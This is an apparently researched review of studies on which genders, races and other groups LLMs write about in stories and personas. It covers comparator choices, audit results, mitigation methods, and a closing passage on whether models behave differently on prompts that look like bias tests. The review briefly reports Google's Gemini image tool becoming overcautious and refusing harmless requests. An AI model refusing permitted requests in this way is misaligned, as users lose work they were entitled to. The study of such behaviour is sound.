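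Children make the premise harder to apply, because many of the population figures include them and they can't be chief executives. Counting only adults seems reasonable, but then the job affects who counts, and it isn't obvious why the rule should exclude children but not adults who lack the right qualifications. Zheng and colleagues allow a target restricted in this way if somebody defends it separately. They also accept workforce figures when the purpose is to simulate a workforce or reconstruct a historical one. Their argument shows that an auditor has to justify using occupational shares, but not that resident population is the right target for stories about chief executives.

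Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, offer a more general way to see what people are disagreeing about. They use a principle from political philosophy called fair equality of chances. It distinguishes morally decisive factors, such as need or merit, which can justify unequal outcomes, from morally arbitrary ones, which can't. A system is fair if people who are alike in the decisive factors have the same prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their arbitrary characteristics:

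F(· | s, d) = F(· | s′, d)

Here F is the distribution of the benefit or harm, d is the level of the decisive factors, and s and s′ are any two sets of arbitrary characteristics, such as being a man or a woman.

Invented characters don't receive benefits, so we have to interpret the principle to apply it to them. Suppose each generated chief executive represents one real person, and being represented is the benefit. If living in the country is the only decisive factor, every resident has the same chance and the groups get their shares of the population. If holding the job is decisive, they get their shares of that job's workforce. Equal shares follow only if the benefit goes to groups instead of people. We can't choose a comparator from the principle alone, but we can use it to identify the assumption each one requires.

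Zheng and colleagues say that even with a well-defended target, an auditor needs two bridge premises to get from a score to a conclusion about fairness. Premise A is that unfairness in who appears consists of distance from the ideal target, meaning the one that would survive every possible argument. Someone who cares only about minimum visibility would reject this premise. Premise B is that the measured score is close to that ideal distance. This requires the sample to reflect the model's real tendencies, the census to reflect the relevant public, and the arguments so far to have found the right target. Generating more stories helps only with the first of these requirements.

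### When group differences are facts

Truong and colleagues examined three popular measures of stereotyping and found that all three rest on the assumption that no difference between groups can be justified. This assumption is common. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

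Wang and colleagues reply that some differences are facts, and that a good model's answers should reflect them. The US military draft applies only to men. A synagogue looking for an executive director may, in some circumstances, restrict its search to Reform Jews. Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions in eight sets and tested ten models. The correct answer distinguishes between groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half, so a model can't do well by always doing one or the other. They found that existing methods for reducing bias, such as having the model correct itself on moral grounds, can make models worse at recognising real differences.

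Wang and colleagues distinguish between descriptive questions about how the world is and normative questions about how it should be. One of their descriptive sets covers which groups hold more than their share of certain jobs. A normative set covers whether there should be a greater effort to increase a group's representation in a job. A model can correctly report that most chief executives are men without having to match that occupational share in its fiction.

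In a third category, which Wang and colleagues call correlation tests, it is unclear whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. A request for a story about a chief executive fits this description. They built no tests of this kind because they considered them too underspecified. Their work therefore provides no comparator for open prompts, but it does rule out applying one demographic mix to every prompt. For example, when Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China, the request already contained the relevant facts.

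### How much the comparator changes the score

Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark, AP-Bench, to measure how the choice of comparator affects the results. Six models produced 51,840 stories and character sketches, covering six jobs in 12 places, including the United States, Nigeria, India and China. Half of the prompts required the model to state the character's gender, race, religion and sexual orientation. The main results use only these prompts, because most stories mentioned only gender when the prompt left the attributes open.

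The overall score averages the Jensen-Shannon divergences for race, religion and sexual orientation. Measured against population targets, it ranged from 0.508 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.606 for Qwen3.7-Max. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the population targets with equal shares and changed nothing else, each model's overall score fell by only 0.04 to 0.07, because much larger changes in individual batches partly cancelled out. Individual batch scores rose or fell by an average of 0.279 to 0.355, depending on the model. With a pass mark of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, between 12.8% and 40.0% of the weighted results switched between pass and fail.

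Sexual orientation accounts for much of the divergence. On that attribute alone, the models scored between 0.776 and 0.933. At least 94% of people in every reference population are heterosexual, so scores that high are possible only if most of the characters were not heterosexual. The choice of comparator matters here. Against the US population, a batch of 30 American characters who are all gay or lesbian would score about 0.93, and a batch of 30 heterosexual characters would score 0.03. Against equal shares of the four categories, both batches would score 0.55.

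The prompts probably contributed to this result, since an instruction to state a character's orientation may suggest that it is worth remarking on. Without sexual orientation, the overall scores would be between 0.31 and 0.46. These gaps are still large, but they also come from prompts that required the attributes.

When the prompts left everything open, Zheng and colleagues could compare only gender across all six models, and the scores ranged from 0.116 to 0.291. For the American stories, they also compared the output with occupational shares. All six models were further from the workforce than from the population, by an average of 0.03 to 0.06 across the six jobs, so merely mirroring the labour market doesn't explain these results.

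AP-Bench is also limited because it scores race in only five of the 12 places and scores each attribute separately, which can hide missing combinations such as Black women. It measures distance from a target, not harm. All of its main prompts are in English, and the choice of language may affect results a great deal. In a preliminary test of one DeepSeek model, women made up 68.4% of the characters with English prompts and 43.2% with matching Chinese prompts.

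## Whom do models write about when race and gender are left open?

In the largest audit of open prompts, van der Linden and colleagues asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to generate profiles of people in 41 US occupations. They requested 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model except DeepSeek, which supplied 1,000. These counts add up to about 1.27 million profiles, although the paper reports over 1.5 million. They sent each request in a fresh conversation and compared the results with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' workforce figures for 2023.

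The models usually gave most profiles in an occupation the same gender. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender, and GPT-4 gave 99% of them the same gender. Gemini varied more, but one gender still made up more than 90% of the profiles in 20 of the 41 occupations. This is modal generation, because most of these occupations are far more mixed in reality.

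The models sometimes reversed an occupation's real gender majority. This happened in 27 of the 164 combinations of four models and 41 occupations, and in 20 of those 27, a male majority became a female one. Women are 23% of real chefs but were 59% to 100% of the chefs the four models wrote about, depending on the model. Gemini had the most reversals, with ten. Women were 78% of its engineers and 85% of its software developers, compared with 15% and 20% in the workforce. Men were most over-represented in manual jobs such as truck driver and electrician.

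Race varied more than gender, though still less than in the real workforce. In the typical occupation, the most common racial group accounted for 97% of DeepSeek's profiles, 86% of Mistral's, 79% of GPT-4's and 62% of Gemini's. Gemini's racial mix within each job was, on average, about as varied as the real one, yet 99.9% of its housekeepers and 96% of its cooks were Hispanic. Nearly every housekeeper was Hispanic in all four models, compared with about half in the real workforce.

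Averaged over all occupations and models, White workers were 31 percentage points below their official share and Black workers were 9 points below. Hispanic workers were 17 points above and Asian workers 12 points above. Although smaller in points, the shortfall for Black workers amounts to most of their official share. Black workers remained visible in only a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's profiles.

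### Shift and exaggeration

An average can hide two different patterns. A model might add a few women to every job, or it might exaggerate existing differences by making nurses even more female and electricians even more male. Van der Linden and colleagues separate the two with a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the model's shares:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β(x − x₀)

Here x is a group's real share of an occupation, p is its share of the model's profiles for that occupation, and x₀ is its real share in the median occupation. In the median occupation the last term is zero, so the intercept α alone determines the model's share. The researchers treat the gap between that share and x₀ as the general shift for or against the group. The slope β is how fast the model's share rises with the real share, and a steep slope means the model exaggerates real differences between occupations.

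| Group | Average gap (points) | Gap at the median occupation (points) | Real differences between jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32.1 | exaggerated |
| Black | −9 | −10.8 | flattened |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 | exaggerated |
| Asian | +12 | +3.4 | exaggerated |
| Women | slightly positive | −6.1 | exaggerated |

Here, "flattened" describes the near-total absence of Black people from the profiles, not an improvement in representation. The regression estimates that they make up about 0.3% of the profiles in an occupation where their real share is 11%. Because their estimated share stays near zero for most jobs, it can't exaggerate the differences between those jobs.

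The result for women looks contradictory, since the models over-represent them on average and under-represent them in the regression. The published coefficients show how both can be true. The median occupation is about 36% female, and the curve for all four models together runs as follows:

| Real share of women | Share on the fitted curve | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | −15 |
| 36% | 30% | −6 |
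| 50% | 73% | +23 |
| 80% | 99% | +19 |

The curve matches the real share of women at about 39%. Below that point the models underrepresent women by up to 16 percentage points, and above it they overrepresent them by up to 31, so women can be overrepresented on average across all jobs. The median occupation is just below the crossing point, where women are underrepresented. Because the curve is so steep, the intercept, which describes one kind of job, is a poor guide to the others.

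Whether models appear to over- or under-represent women also depends on how the regression treats unusual occupations. The main results come from a robust regression, which gives less weight to occupations that could distort the fit. When each model is fitted separately, GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek over-represent women at the median occupation by 7 to 11 points, and only Gemini under-represents them, by 7.6. But an ordinary regression on the same Gemini data puts women about 1 point above their real share. Gemini writes about many female engineers and software developers, which doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, so the robust regression probably gives those occupations less weight. Neither result reliably summarizes how the models represent women overall.

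Asian workers show a similar split. GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek each under-represent them by 3 to 4 points at the median occupation, and their profiles for a typical job rarely include an Asian worker. Yet the average over all jobs and models is 12 points too high, partly because of a few extreme cases. The Asian share of biologists in Mistral's profiles was 87 points above the official figure, and the Asian share of librarians in DeepSeek's was 82 points above.

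### How much of the White shortfall is real?

The average gaps for the four racial and ethnic groups add up to −11 points. They would add up to zero if both sets of shares counted everyone exactly once, but the official figures also count Hispanic workers by race. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* lists national shares for 2021 of 77.5% White, 12.3% Black, 6.6% Asian and 18.0% Hispanic, a total of 114.4%. The models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of their profiles.

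The overlap must be at least 11 points, and it could be about 15, because around 4% of workers belong to none of the three listed races. If all the overlap involves White Hispanic workers, removing them from the official White share reduces the White shortfall from 31 points to between 16 and 20. If we instead follow the official practice and count the models' Hispanic characters as White too, the shortfall almost disappears, because those characters make up roughly 28% to 32% of all profiles.

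The published figure of 31 points compares White people who aren't Hispanic with White people in general, and either correction fixes this inconsistency. The models do underrepresent non-Hispanic White workers, but by much less than 31 points. Double counting can't explain the near absence of Black workers or the most extreme cases, such as Mistral's biologists.

The same overlap undermines a finding about mixed-race people. Van der Linden and colleagues report a "near-complete erasure of mixed-race identity" because about 33% of real cooks have more than one label, compared with almost none of the generated ones. They explain in an appendix that the official figure mostly reflects Hispanic workers who also report a race. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by sex, occupation, class of worker*, White, Black and Asian workers make up 96.2% of the 2023 total, which leaves under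 4% for all other races and people of several races combined. This comparison therefore can't show that the models neglect mixed-race people, though they may well do so.

### What the 2023 models wrote

Shieh and colleagues found a different pattern in an earlier study. Between August and November 2023, they collected 500,000 texts from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Their prompts covered 50 everyday American situations: 15 school subjects, 15 occupations, and 20 scenes between romantic partners, friends or siblings. Each situation had one version that specified no power difference, such as two partners going on a date, and another that gave one character more power, such as a partner who pays the bill.

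The two versions let the researchers separate omission from subordination. In the neutral stories, Shieh and colleagues found that minority groups appeared less often than their share of the US population, in some cases by a factor of about a hundred. When the prompt added a weaker character, the same groups appeared much more often, but mostly in that role, as patients, defendants, friends who borrow money, or struggling students like the Marias described earlier. Claude made a character called Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once. The exact ratio means little, since a second star student would have halved it, but Claude clearly cast Juan as the struggling student far more often.

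Two years later, the persona audit found too many Hispanic and Asian workers and too few White ones. The studies differ in too many ways to show that newer models had overcorrected. Shieh and colleagues inferred race from first names in stories, whereas van der Linden and colleagues had the models state it on a form, and only the persona audit was entirely about jobs.

The content of the prompt may matter more than the year. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models the answers to a personality questionnaire and asked each to invent a person who would give them, without specifying a job. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3. Between 62% and 100% of the people they invented were White, and fewer than 1% were Black. For GPT-4o, 99% were White. So models from this period don't generally underrepresent White people,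 and may do so only when the prompt names a job that has its own stereotype. Black people were nearly absent whether or not the prompt named a job.

Gender was just as unstable. All of the smaller Llama model's characters were men, while 91% of GPT-3.5's were women. Amidei and colleagues then altered the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. Claude's share of non-binary characters rose from 3% to 97%, and GPT-4o's from 29% to 89%. The researchers know of no evidence linking the trait to being non-binary. A prompt that doesn't specify gender can therefore push a model strongly towards one answer.

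### Newer models and other countries

Several audits from 2026 confirm that models tilt towards women when responding to English prompts about work, as they did with the chief executives in Zheng and colleagues' study. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, write 9,600 stories about workers, specifying only each person's job and whether they had a degree. In all but the most male-dominated of the 15 occupations, the model made the worker a woman more often than women's share of US workers in that occupation would predict. Saying that the worker had a university degree doubled the odds that the model made them a woman.

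Outside that setting, the imbalance often reverses, and models write more about male characters. Feminine leads were rare in the animal stories described earlier, and men often outnumber women in stories in other languages too. In *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026), GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models wrote 93 stories in Urdu from gender-neutral prompts. Of these, 70 had a male protagonist and 19 had a female one.

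In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about who usually performs 22 jobs and household tasks. They put the same questions to eight models, including GPT-5.1, and separately had the models write material for films, podcasts and other media about someone in each role. The models' direct answers largely agreed with those of local respondents, but their written material featured many more men. Across the five general-purpose models, the direct answers implied that 44% of the people in these roles were men, compared with 66% in the written material. For cooks, the share was 16% in the direct answers and 79% in the written material.

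The first percentage in each pair is approximate, because Kazemi and colleagues had to convert answers such as "most often men" into numbers (75% in that case). The conversion alone doesn't explain the direction of the difference, since most of the difference remained when they scored both tasks on the same three-point scale.

An audit in English alone would have missed most of the shift towards men for India, Kenya and Nigeria. The shift was small and statistically insignificant with English prompts, but four to six times larger in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili. There was no shift in Hausa.

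Naming a country in an English prompt can also change how large a gender skew is. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) had the much older GPT-3.5 write 360 stories about nine professions in Canada, Germany, India and Bangladesh. Overall, 90% of the nurses were female, and the stereotypes mostly ran in the same direction in every country. The gender split varied most for civil engineers, who were women in six of the ten German stories and none of the ten Indian ones. With so few stories, some of that variation could be due to chance.

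### Why are the defaults skewed?

The most obvious explanation is the text that models learn from. *How far can bias go?* (2024) tested this explanation on an earlier OLMo model, whose training text is public. The base model, which has only learned to continue text, closely followed the proportions of men and women that its training text associated with each job, but it gave women a smaller share than the text did in every occupation. Shared training text would help explain why models from the United States, China and France make similar choices, but van der Linden and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no access to their four models' training text.

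The kind of text requested may also matter. Kazemi and colleagues note that about 75% of characters in film and television are male, so a model asked for a film script may be imitating film scripts. The resemblance is only suggestive, but one exception is also consistent with models imitating their training text. UlizaLlama3, which its developers adapted for Kenya using conversations mostly involving pregnant women and new mothers, was the only one of the eight models to shift towards women when writing media. N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model with the same underlying design, shifted strongly towards men. This comparison covers only two models, and UlizaLlama3's shift was at the edge of statistical significance.

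Training text is a weaker explanation for why so many invented chefs and engineers are women. The tilt may come from post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into a useful assistant. Gadhia and colleagues could examine these stages separately because OLMo 3's developers released a copy of the model after each one. The first stage trains the model to imitate example answers, the second to favour the better of two answers, and the third to solve tasks that software can check.

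The odds that a person was a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first stage as in the base model, 2.77 times as high after the second and 3.14 times as high after the third. For a job in which half the people were women in the base model's output, these ratios would raise the share to 70%, 73% and 76%. The ranking of jobs stayed the same, so secretaries were still far more likely to be women than carpenters were.

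This is the best available evidence on causes, but it doesn't show that post-training created the tilt. The base model already gave women more than their workforce share in nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers checked. A base model can't follow instructions, so it also received a different prompt, and some of the first and largest increase may come from the wording. The later increases are small relative to the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval after the second stage runs from 1.65 to 4.65, which includes the estimates for the other two stages.

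The example answers do not contain an obvious cause either. Words for women were only 7.7% more common in them than words for men, and most of their mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. A model that copied those proportions would have written about more male workers. Gadhia and colleagues studied one small model, and companies that keep their training data private may have reached similar results in a different way.

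Some developers may have deliberately adjusted whom their models write about. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that Google did this with Gemini, which had the most varied racial mix and the most jobs with a reversed gender majority. Both results fit reports that Google tuned Gemini for diversity, but those reports arose from an episode involving its image generator, so the similar pattern in text is only circumstantial evidence. If Google did tune its text model this way, the tuning barely changed how often the model made housekeepers and cooks Hispanic.

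None of these explanations accounts for how little the people in each job vary. Most models make nearly all of their engineers the same gender, even though a model that learned that 15% of engineers are women could make 15% of its engineers women. Training that judges answers one at a time could produce this result. If a female nurse seems slightly more typical than a male one, the training can favor the answer with the female nurse in every comparison and never reward the model for making an occasional nurse a man.

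Some models also repeat characteristics other than gender and race, which is consistent with this account. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) had 12 models generate 10,000 personas each and counted duplicates. Mistral-medium, one of the most uniform models in the occupational audit, produced more than 2,000, while GPT-5 produced three. GPT-5's result doesn't show that its characters are demographically varied, because a model could avoid duplicates and still give every nurse the same gender.

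Favouring the typical case also can't explain which group a model favours. Most real chefs are men, so a model that always chose the typical chef would never have chosen a woman. The tendency to repeat one answer and the choice of that answer probably have separate causes. Van der Linden and colleagues propose asking for "a typical" engineer in some prompts and "a random" one in others, to see whether the second wording produces a wider mix. They can't repeat the whole audit that way, because the providers have retired some of the models.

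## Does balancing the mix make the text fair?

Users may be able to change the mix of groups in a model's output by asking for "a random engineer" instead of "a typical engineer". They can also ask for a balanced mix outright, or have the model criticise and rewrite its first answer. Developers can retrain the model towards chosen shares of each group. These methods work much better on lists and forms than on stories, and text with the intended mix can still describe some groups more narrowly than others.

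### Asking for balance

In *Improving Diversity of Demographic Representation in Large Language Models*, an early attempt from Google, Lahoti, Blumm and colleagues (2023) asked the company's Flan-PaLM model to name people in 105 professions. The answers were lists of real people, so the researchers measured variety within each list instead of across many conversations, using entropy, which is 0 when everyone on a list belongs to one group. Average entropy was 0.02 bits for gender and 0.04 for ethnicity. Telling the model to write an answer that "has diversity" raised these only to 0.03 and 0.10.

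Their own method has the model revise its answer in four steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It writes several critiques of how the answer lacks diversity, with suggestions.
3. It receives all the critiques as a list and writes several new drafts.
4. It votes repeatedly on which draft is most diverse and answers the question best, and the draft with the most votes becomes the final answer.

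Entropy rose to 0.33 for gender and 0.76 for ethnicity, and to 0.49 and 1.08 when the prompts also included five hand-written examples. A list of one woman and eight or nine men would have a gender entropy of about 0.49, so even the best version was far from equal numbers of women and men.

The starting scores are misleadingly low because only 26% of the original answers named anyone, and answers that named nobody scored 0. Among the original answers that named people, the averages were about 0.08 for gender and 0.15 for ethnicity. Among the revised answers without examples that named people, they were 0.35 and 0.82, so most of the improvement is real.

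*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, from September 2025, tests two ways of prompting models for balance. For each of 25 occupational groups, the researchers asked three models to write 24 short stories about people in that group in a single request. They then repeated the request with an instruction to keep ethnicities and genders "equal and balanced". In the last round, they showed each model a tally of its first batch, asked it to explain the distribution, and included the explanation in a new request for balance.

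Under the original request, women were 51.5% of each model's characters, so the overall count did not reveal a problem. The table shows the share of occupational groups in which exactly 12 of the 24 characters were women.

| Model | Original request | Request for balance | Balance plus explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

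Adding the explanation helped Claude, but the other two models did better with the simple request. Claude's improvement may have another cause, since the last request also asked for gender balance within each ethnicity and the simple one didn't. The researchers report that the explanations never contradicted the stories. But each model had already seen its own tally, so this consistency is weak evidence that the explanations describe how it chose the characters.

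The last request also changed some of the wording. Claude had often used words such as "explained" and "patient" for Asian and Pacific Islander characters, and now used "implemented" and "led" more. The researchers saw this as a shift towards agency, though they based this on word clouds and clusters of descriptive words.

Asking for 24 stories at once makes balance easier, because the model can account for the characters it has already written. A model that writes one story per conversation has no record of earlier characters, so if the prompt says that half should be women, it can comply only by choosing at random each time. One way around this is to vary the prompts. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, write several versions of a prompt with cues from different cultures and languages, then combine the answers.

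### Training towards stated shares

In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) build the random choice into the model. Each group has a special marker, and the model produces one of these markers at random before it writes anything else. Training adjusts the markers' probabilities to match a target and teaches the model to write about a woman after the marker for women and a man after the marker for men.

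The part of the training that sets the probabilities minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here q is a group's share in the target and p is the probability of its marker. The result is 0 when the two distributions match. It grows without limit as p approaches 0 for any group in the target, so training heavily penalises a model that leaves a group out.

Jiang and colleagues tested four small open models on 39 occupations in the US and UK, with 100 answers per occupation. Most of the tests asked the model to state the worker's gender or race, and one asked for a story about a day in the worker's life. The score is the average absolute difference between a group's share in the answers and in the target. With two genders, an error of 0.30 means that women's share was off by an average of 30 percentage points. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, using American occupations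 for gender:

| Method | Gender, equal shares | Gender, labour statistics | Race, equal shares | Gender in stories, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.306 | 0.130 | 0.319 | 0.38 |
| Target described in the prompt | 0.409 | 0.231 | 0.240 | 0.35 |
| Training on examples in the target proportions | 0.051 | 0.247 | 0.123 | 0.37 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 0.500 | 0.177 | 0.264 | 0.36 |
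| Markers with target probabilities | 0.061 | 0.086 | 0.111 | 0.38 |

The highest possible error for race is 0.32, because the target is an equal share for each of five categories. The unchanged model's error was 0.319, which means it gave almost everyone in an occupation the same race. Describing the target in the prompt reduced this error but increased both gender errors.

After training on preferred and rejected answers, all four models gave every answer for a given occupation the same gender, for both countries, an error of 0.500 against equal shares. Jiang and colleagues explain that this training pushes a model towards a single best answer. Their result supports the idea that comparing answers one at a time causes modal generation, although it comes from small models trained on one kind of data.

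The markers worked well when the model only had to state the worker's gender, and a version trained on British occupations also worked on American ones for most of the models. Scores on four general tests of ability barely changed. But in stories, one model's gender error was 0.38 both before and after training, and the other three models improved little or got worse. Jiang and colleagues suggest that learned associations between jobs and genders are harder to override in longer text. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so people who use a closed model through a company's service can't apply it themselves.

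A developer who tested only forms could therefore report that the error had fallen from 0.306 to 0.061, even though the stories were as skewed as before.

### When the prompt has already settled the matter

A correction that widens the demographic mix must not apply to every prompt. In February 2024, Google's Gemini image generator applied one too broadly. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) describes pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and an apparent refusal to draw white people. Google paused the generation of images of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

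Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. The feature used the image model Imagen 2, so the episode doesn't show how Google trained its text models.

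Four months earlier, Lahoti and colleagues had tested for a similar problem in text by asking for groups such as female musicians. A good answer would vary the musicians' ethnicity and keep them all women. The critique method did this best. Prompts with five examples of diverse answers, but no critique, followed the user's restriction least often.

That test covers only restrictions the user states. A request for Vikings doesn't mention ethnicity, so a model could pass the musicians test and still make Gemini's mistake. Dhingra argues that whether variation is good or bad depends on the task, and a factual question calls for consistent answers. Historical scenes are difficult because they are partly invented and partly constrained by fact, and a single instruction to diversify applies to both parts alike.

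### What a balanced count can hide

Even where variety is appropriate, changing a group's overall share can leave stereotypes intact. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten models write 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, while men reached that share in only five.

Chen and colleagues then ranked the occupations in each model's output from most male to most female. They compared these rankings with US labour statistics and with ratings, published in 2003, of how strongly people associated each job with men. All ten models' rankings were closer to the ratings than to the labour statistics. Gemini 2.0 Flash's ranking matches the ratings on which of two occupations is more male for roughly 82% of pairs, and matches the labour statistics for roughly 77%. Some of this difference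 may come from the data, because the labour statistics combine jobs that the ratings separate, such as writer and author.

The models had increased the share of women in most jobs, but the ranking of jobs by that share still largely followed stereotypes. Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training added the women, because men led 82% of the stories by GPT-2 XL, an older model that had no post-training. But the newer models differ from GPT-2 XL in many other ways, so the stage-by-stage comparison by Gadhia and colleagues is stronger evidence.

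A model can portray groups differently even when they appear equally often in its text. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, tested whether ChatGPT's texts about some groups were more alike than its texts about others. They asked the July 2023 version of GPT-3.5 for 30-word texts about men and women from four American racial and ethnic groups, in 13 formats including stories and biographies. They collected 500 texts per prompt, for a total of 52,000.

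To measure similarity, they used another language model to turn each text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings and sentence structures tend to get similar lists. They then calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of texts from the same prompt:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom removes the effect of their lengths as vectors. The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Each prompt's 500 texts form 124,750 pairs. In one of the most similar pairs about African American men, both stories open with the words "In a world divided by prejudice" and introduce a hero who overcomes stereotypes.

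Texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more alike than texts about White Americans. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, 0.33 means that a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans about six times in ten. The difference between women and men was only 0.037 standard deviations. The main racial result also appeared with six other ways of producing the embeddings.

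Texts about minority characters were more alike partly because ChatGPT wrote about hardship more often in them. But they were still more alike when Lee and colleagues looked only at stories of hardship, or only at other stories. The model is old and the texts were very short, so the gaps may differ in size in current models. However, every prompt named the group, so making the groups appear equally often would not have removed the difference.

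More recent work finds the same narrowing in word choice. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models write self-descriptions and social media bios as people from 15 groups. They looked for marked words, which appear significantly more often for a group than for a White or male reference group. "Resilience" was common for Black personas, "heritage" for most non-White ones and "faith" for Middle Eastern ones. Some marked words are harmless, and White men had them too, including "beer" and "computer". The texts for nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas tended to be less varied. Up to 10.5% of the Hispanic personas' texts weren't in English, although all the prompts were.

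The results depended on how the prompt introduced the person. A name such as "Ms. Hernandez" produced fewer marked words than "a Hispanic woman", and so did an interview in which the person states their own ethnicity. The simplest way to add Hispanic women to a set of stories is to ask for them by that label. Lutz and colleagues didn't test requests for balance, but their results suggest that using the label could correct the number of Hispanic women and make their portrayal more stereotyped.

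Lists of stereotyped words miss phrases that nobody thought to include. In *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026) look for such phrases by comparing texts that share a scenario but describe different groups. They score each expression by the logarithm of the ratio of its frequencies in the two sets of texts. They tried the method on how Spanish texts represent people with disabilities, counting variants of "faced obstacles" as one expression. Experts then read the passages with the highest scores. "Inspiring" is a compliment in any single story, but it may be a problem if the texts always describe disabled workers as inspiring and describe other workers as reliable.

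### Missing combinations

Separate scores for gender and race can also fail to show that a group such as Black women is missing. Suppose a model writes about 100 doctors, and the target is half women and 20% Black, with the same gender split in each race. The target then includes 10 Black women. If all 20 Black doctors are men and 50 of the other 80 doctors are women, both scores meet the target even though the text includes no Black women.

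| Group | Generated | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0 | 10 |
| Black men | 20 | 10 |
| White women | 50 | 40 |
| White men | 30 | 40 |
| All women | 50 | 50 |
| All Black doctors | 20 | 20 |

The total variation distance is 0 for both gender and race. Across the four combined groups it is 0.20, and there are no Black women.

*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* gives a milder, real example. When the researchers asked Claude for equal and balanced proportions, 51.8% of the characters were women. But the most common of the eight combinations of gender and ethnicity had about 1.8 times its equal share, and the rarest had about half. When they added the explanation, the range narrowed to between 0.7 and 1.3 times an equal share. Ethnicity was uneven on its own, so combinations account for only part of the gap.

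Checking combinations of attributes requires much more text. Two genders and the eight categories in the US census table make 16 groups, and four categories of sexual orientation raise that to 64. With 30 stories, most of these groups would be empty even if the model matched the population perfectly. The auditor also needs a target for each combination, and official statistics may not include one. Jiang and colleagues trained their models on one attribute at a time and left combinations to later research.

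### Does counting invite gaming?

All of this supports an objection to counting. A developer judged by a count can easily improve it by adding women to every job or training on the occupations in the test, without changing portrayal, combinations, or the roles people play. The 2023 stories showed a difference in roles, with Maria appearing far more often when the prompt called for a struggling student. Even a developer who sincerely wanted fairer stories could leave such problems in place by using the marker method, seeing the error on forms fall sharply, and stopping there.

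Counting is still necessary because measures of portrayal don't show whether a group is missing from a model's output. Lee and colleagues stated the group in every prompt, and Lutz and colleagues either stated it or signalled it with a name. Their methods could therefore give a model a good score for its Black characters even if it never wrote about a Black person unprompted. Van der Linden and colleagues found by counting that Black workers were nearly absent from the occupational personas.

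The objection is a good reason not to make a count the only pass mark or the sole aim of training, but it doesn't justify giving up counts. A failed count is also more informative than a passed one. If almost none of a model's thousands of invented workers are Black, careful portrayal of the few who appear can't make up for it. If the shares match the target, the auditor still has to read the stories to see how the workers are portrayed.

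## Do models write different people when a prompt looks like a bias test?

Counting characters and reading stories are only useful if the model writes the same people for an auditor as for everyone else. Many bias tests look nothing like an ordinary request. StereoSet, a well-known one, includes the sentence "Girls tend to be more ____ than boys", with "soft", "determined" and "fish" as the options for filling the gap (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, *Bias in Language Models*, 2025). Tests like this are available online, so models have probably been trained on them and on discussions of which answers count as biased. A model could therefore do well on the test and still write stereotyped stories.

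### Adding the features of a test

In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) studied evaluation framing, the features of a prompt that make it resemble a test. They varied whether the prompt included an explicit instruction and whether it mentioned gender. Each prompt described someone by a physical attribute, such as a moustache or long hair, and the researchers measured whether the model would call that person "he", "she" or "they".

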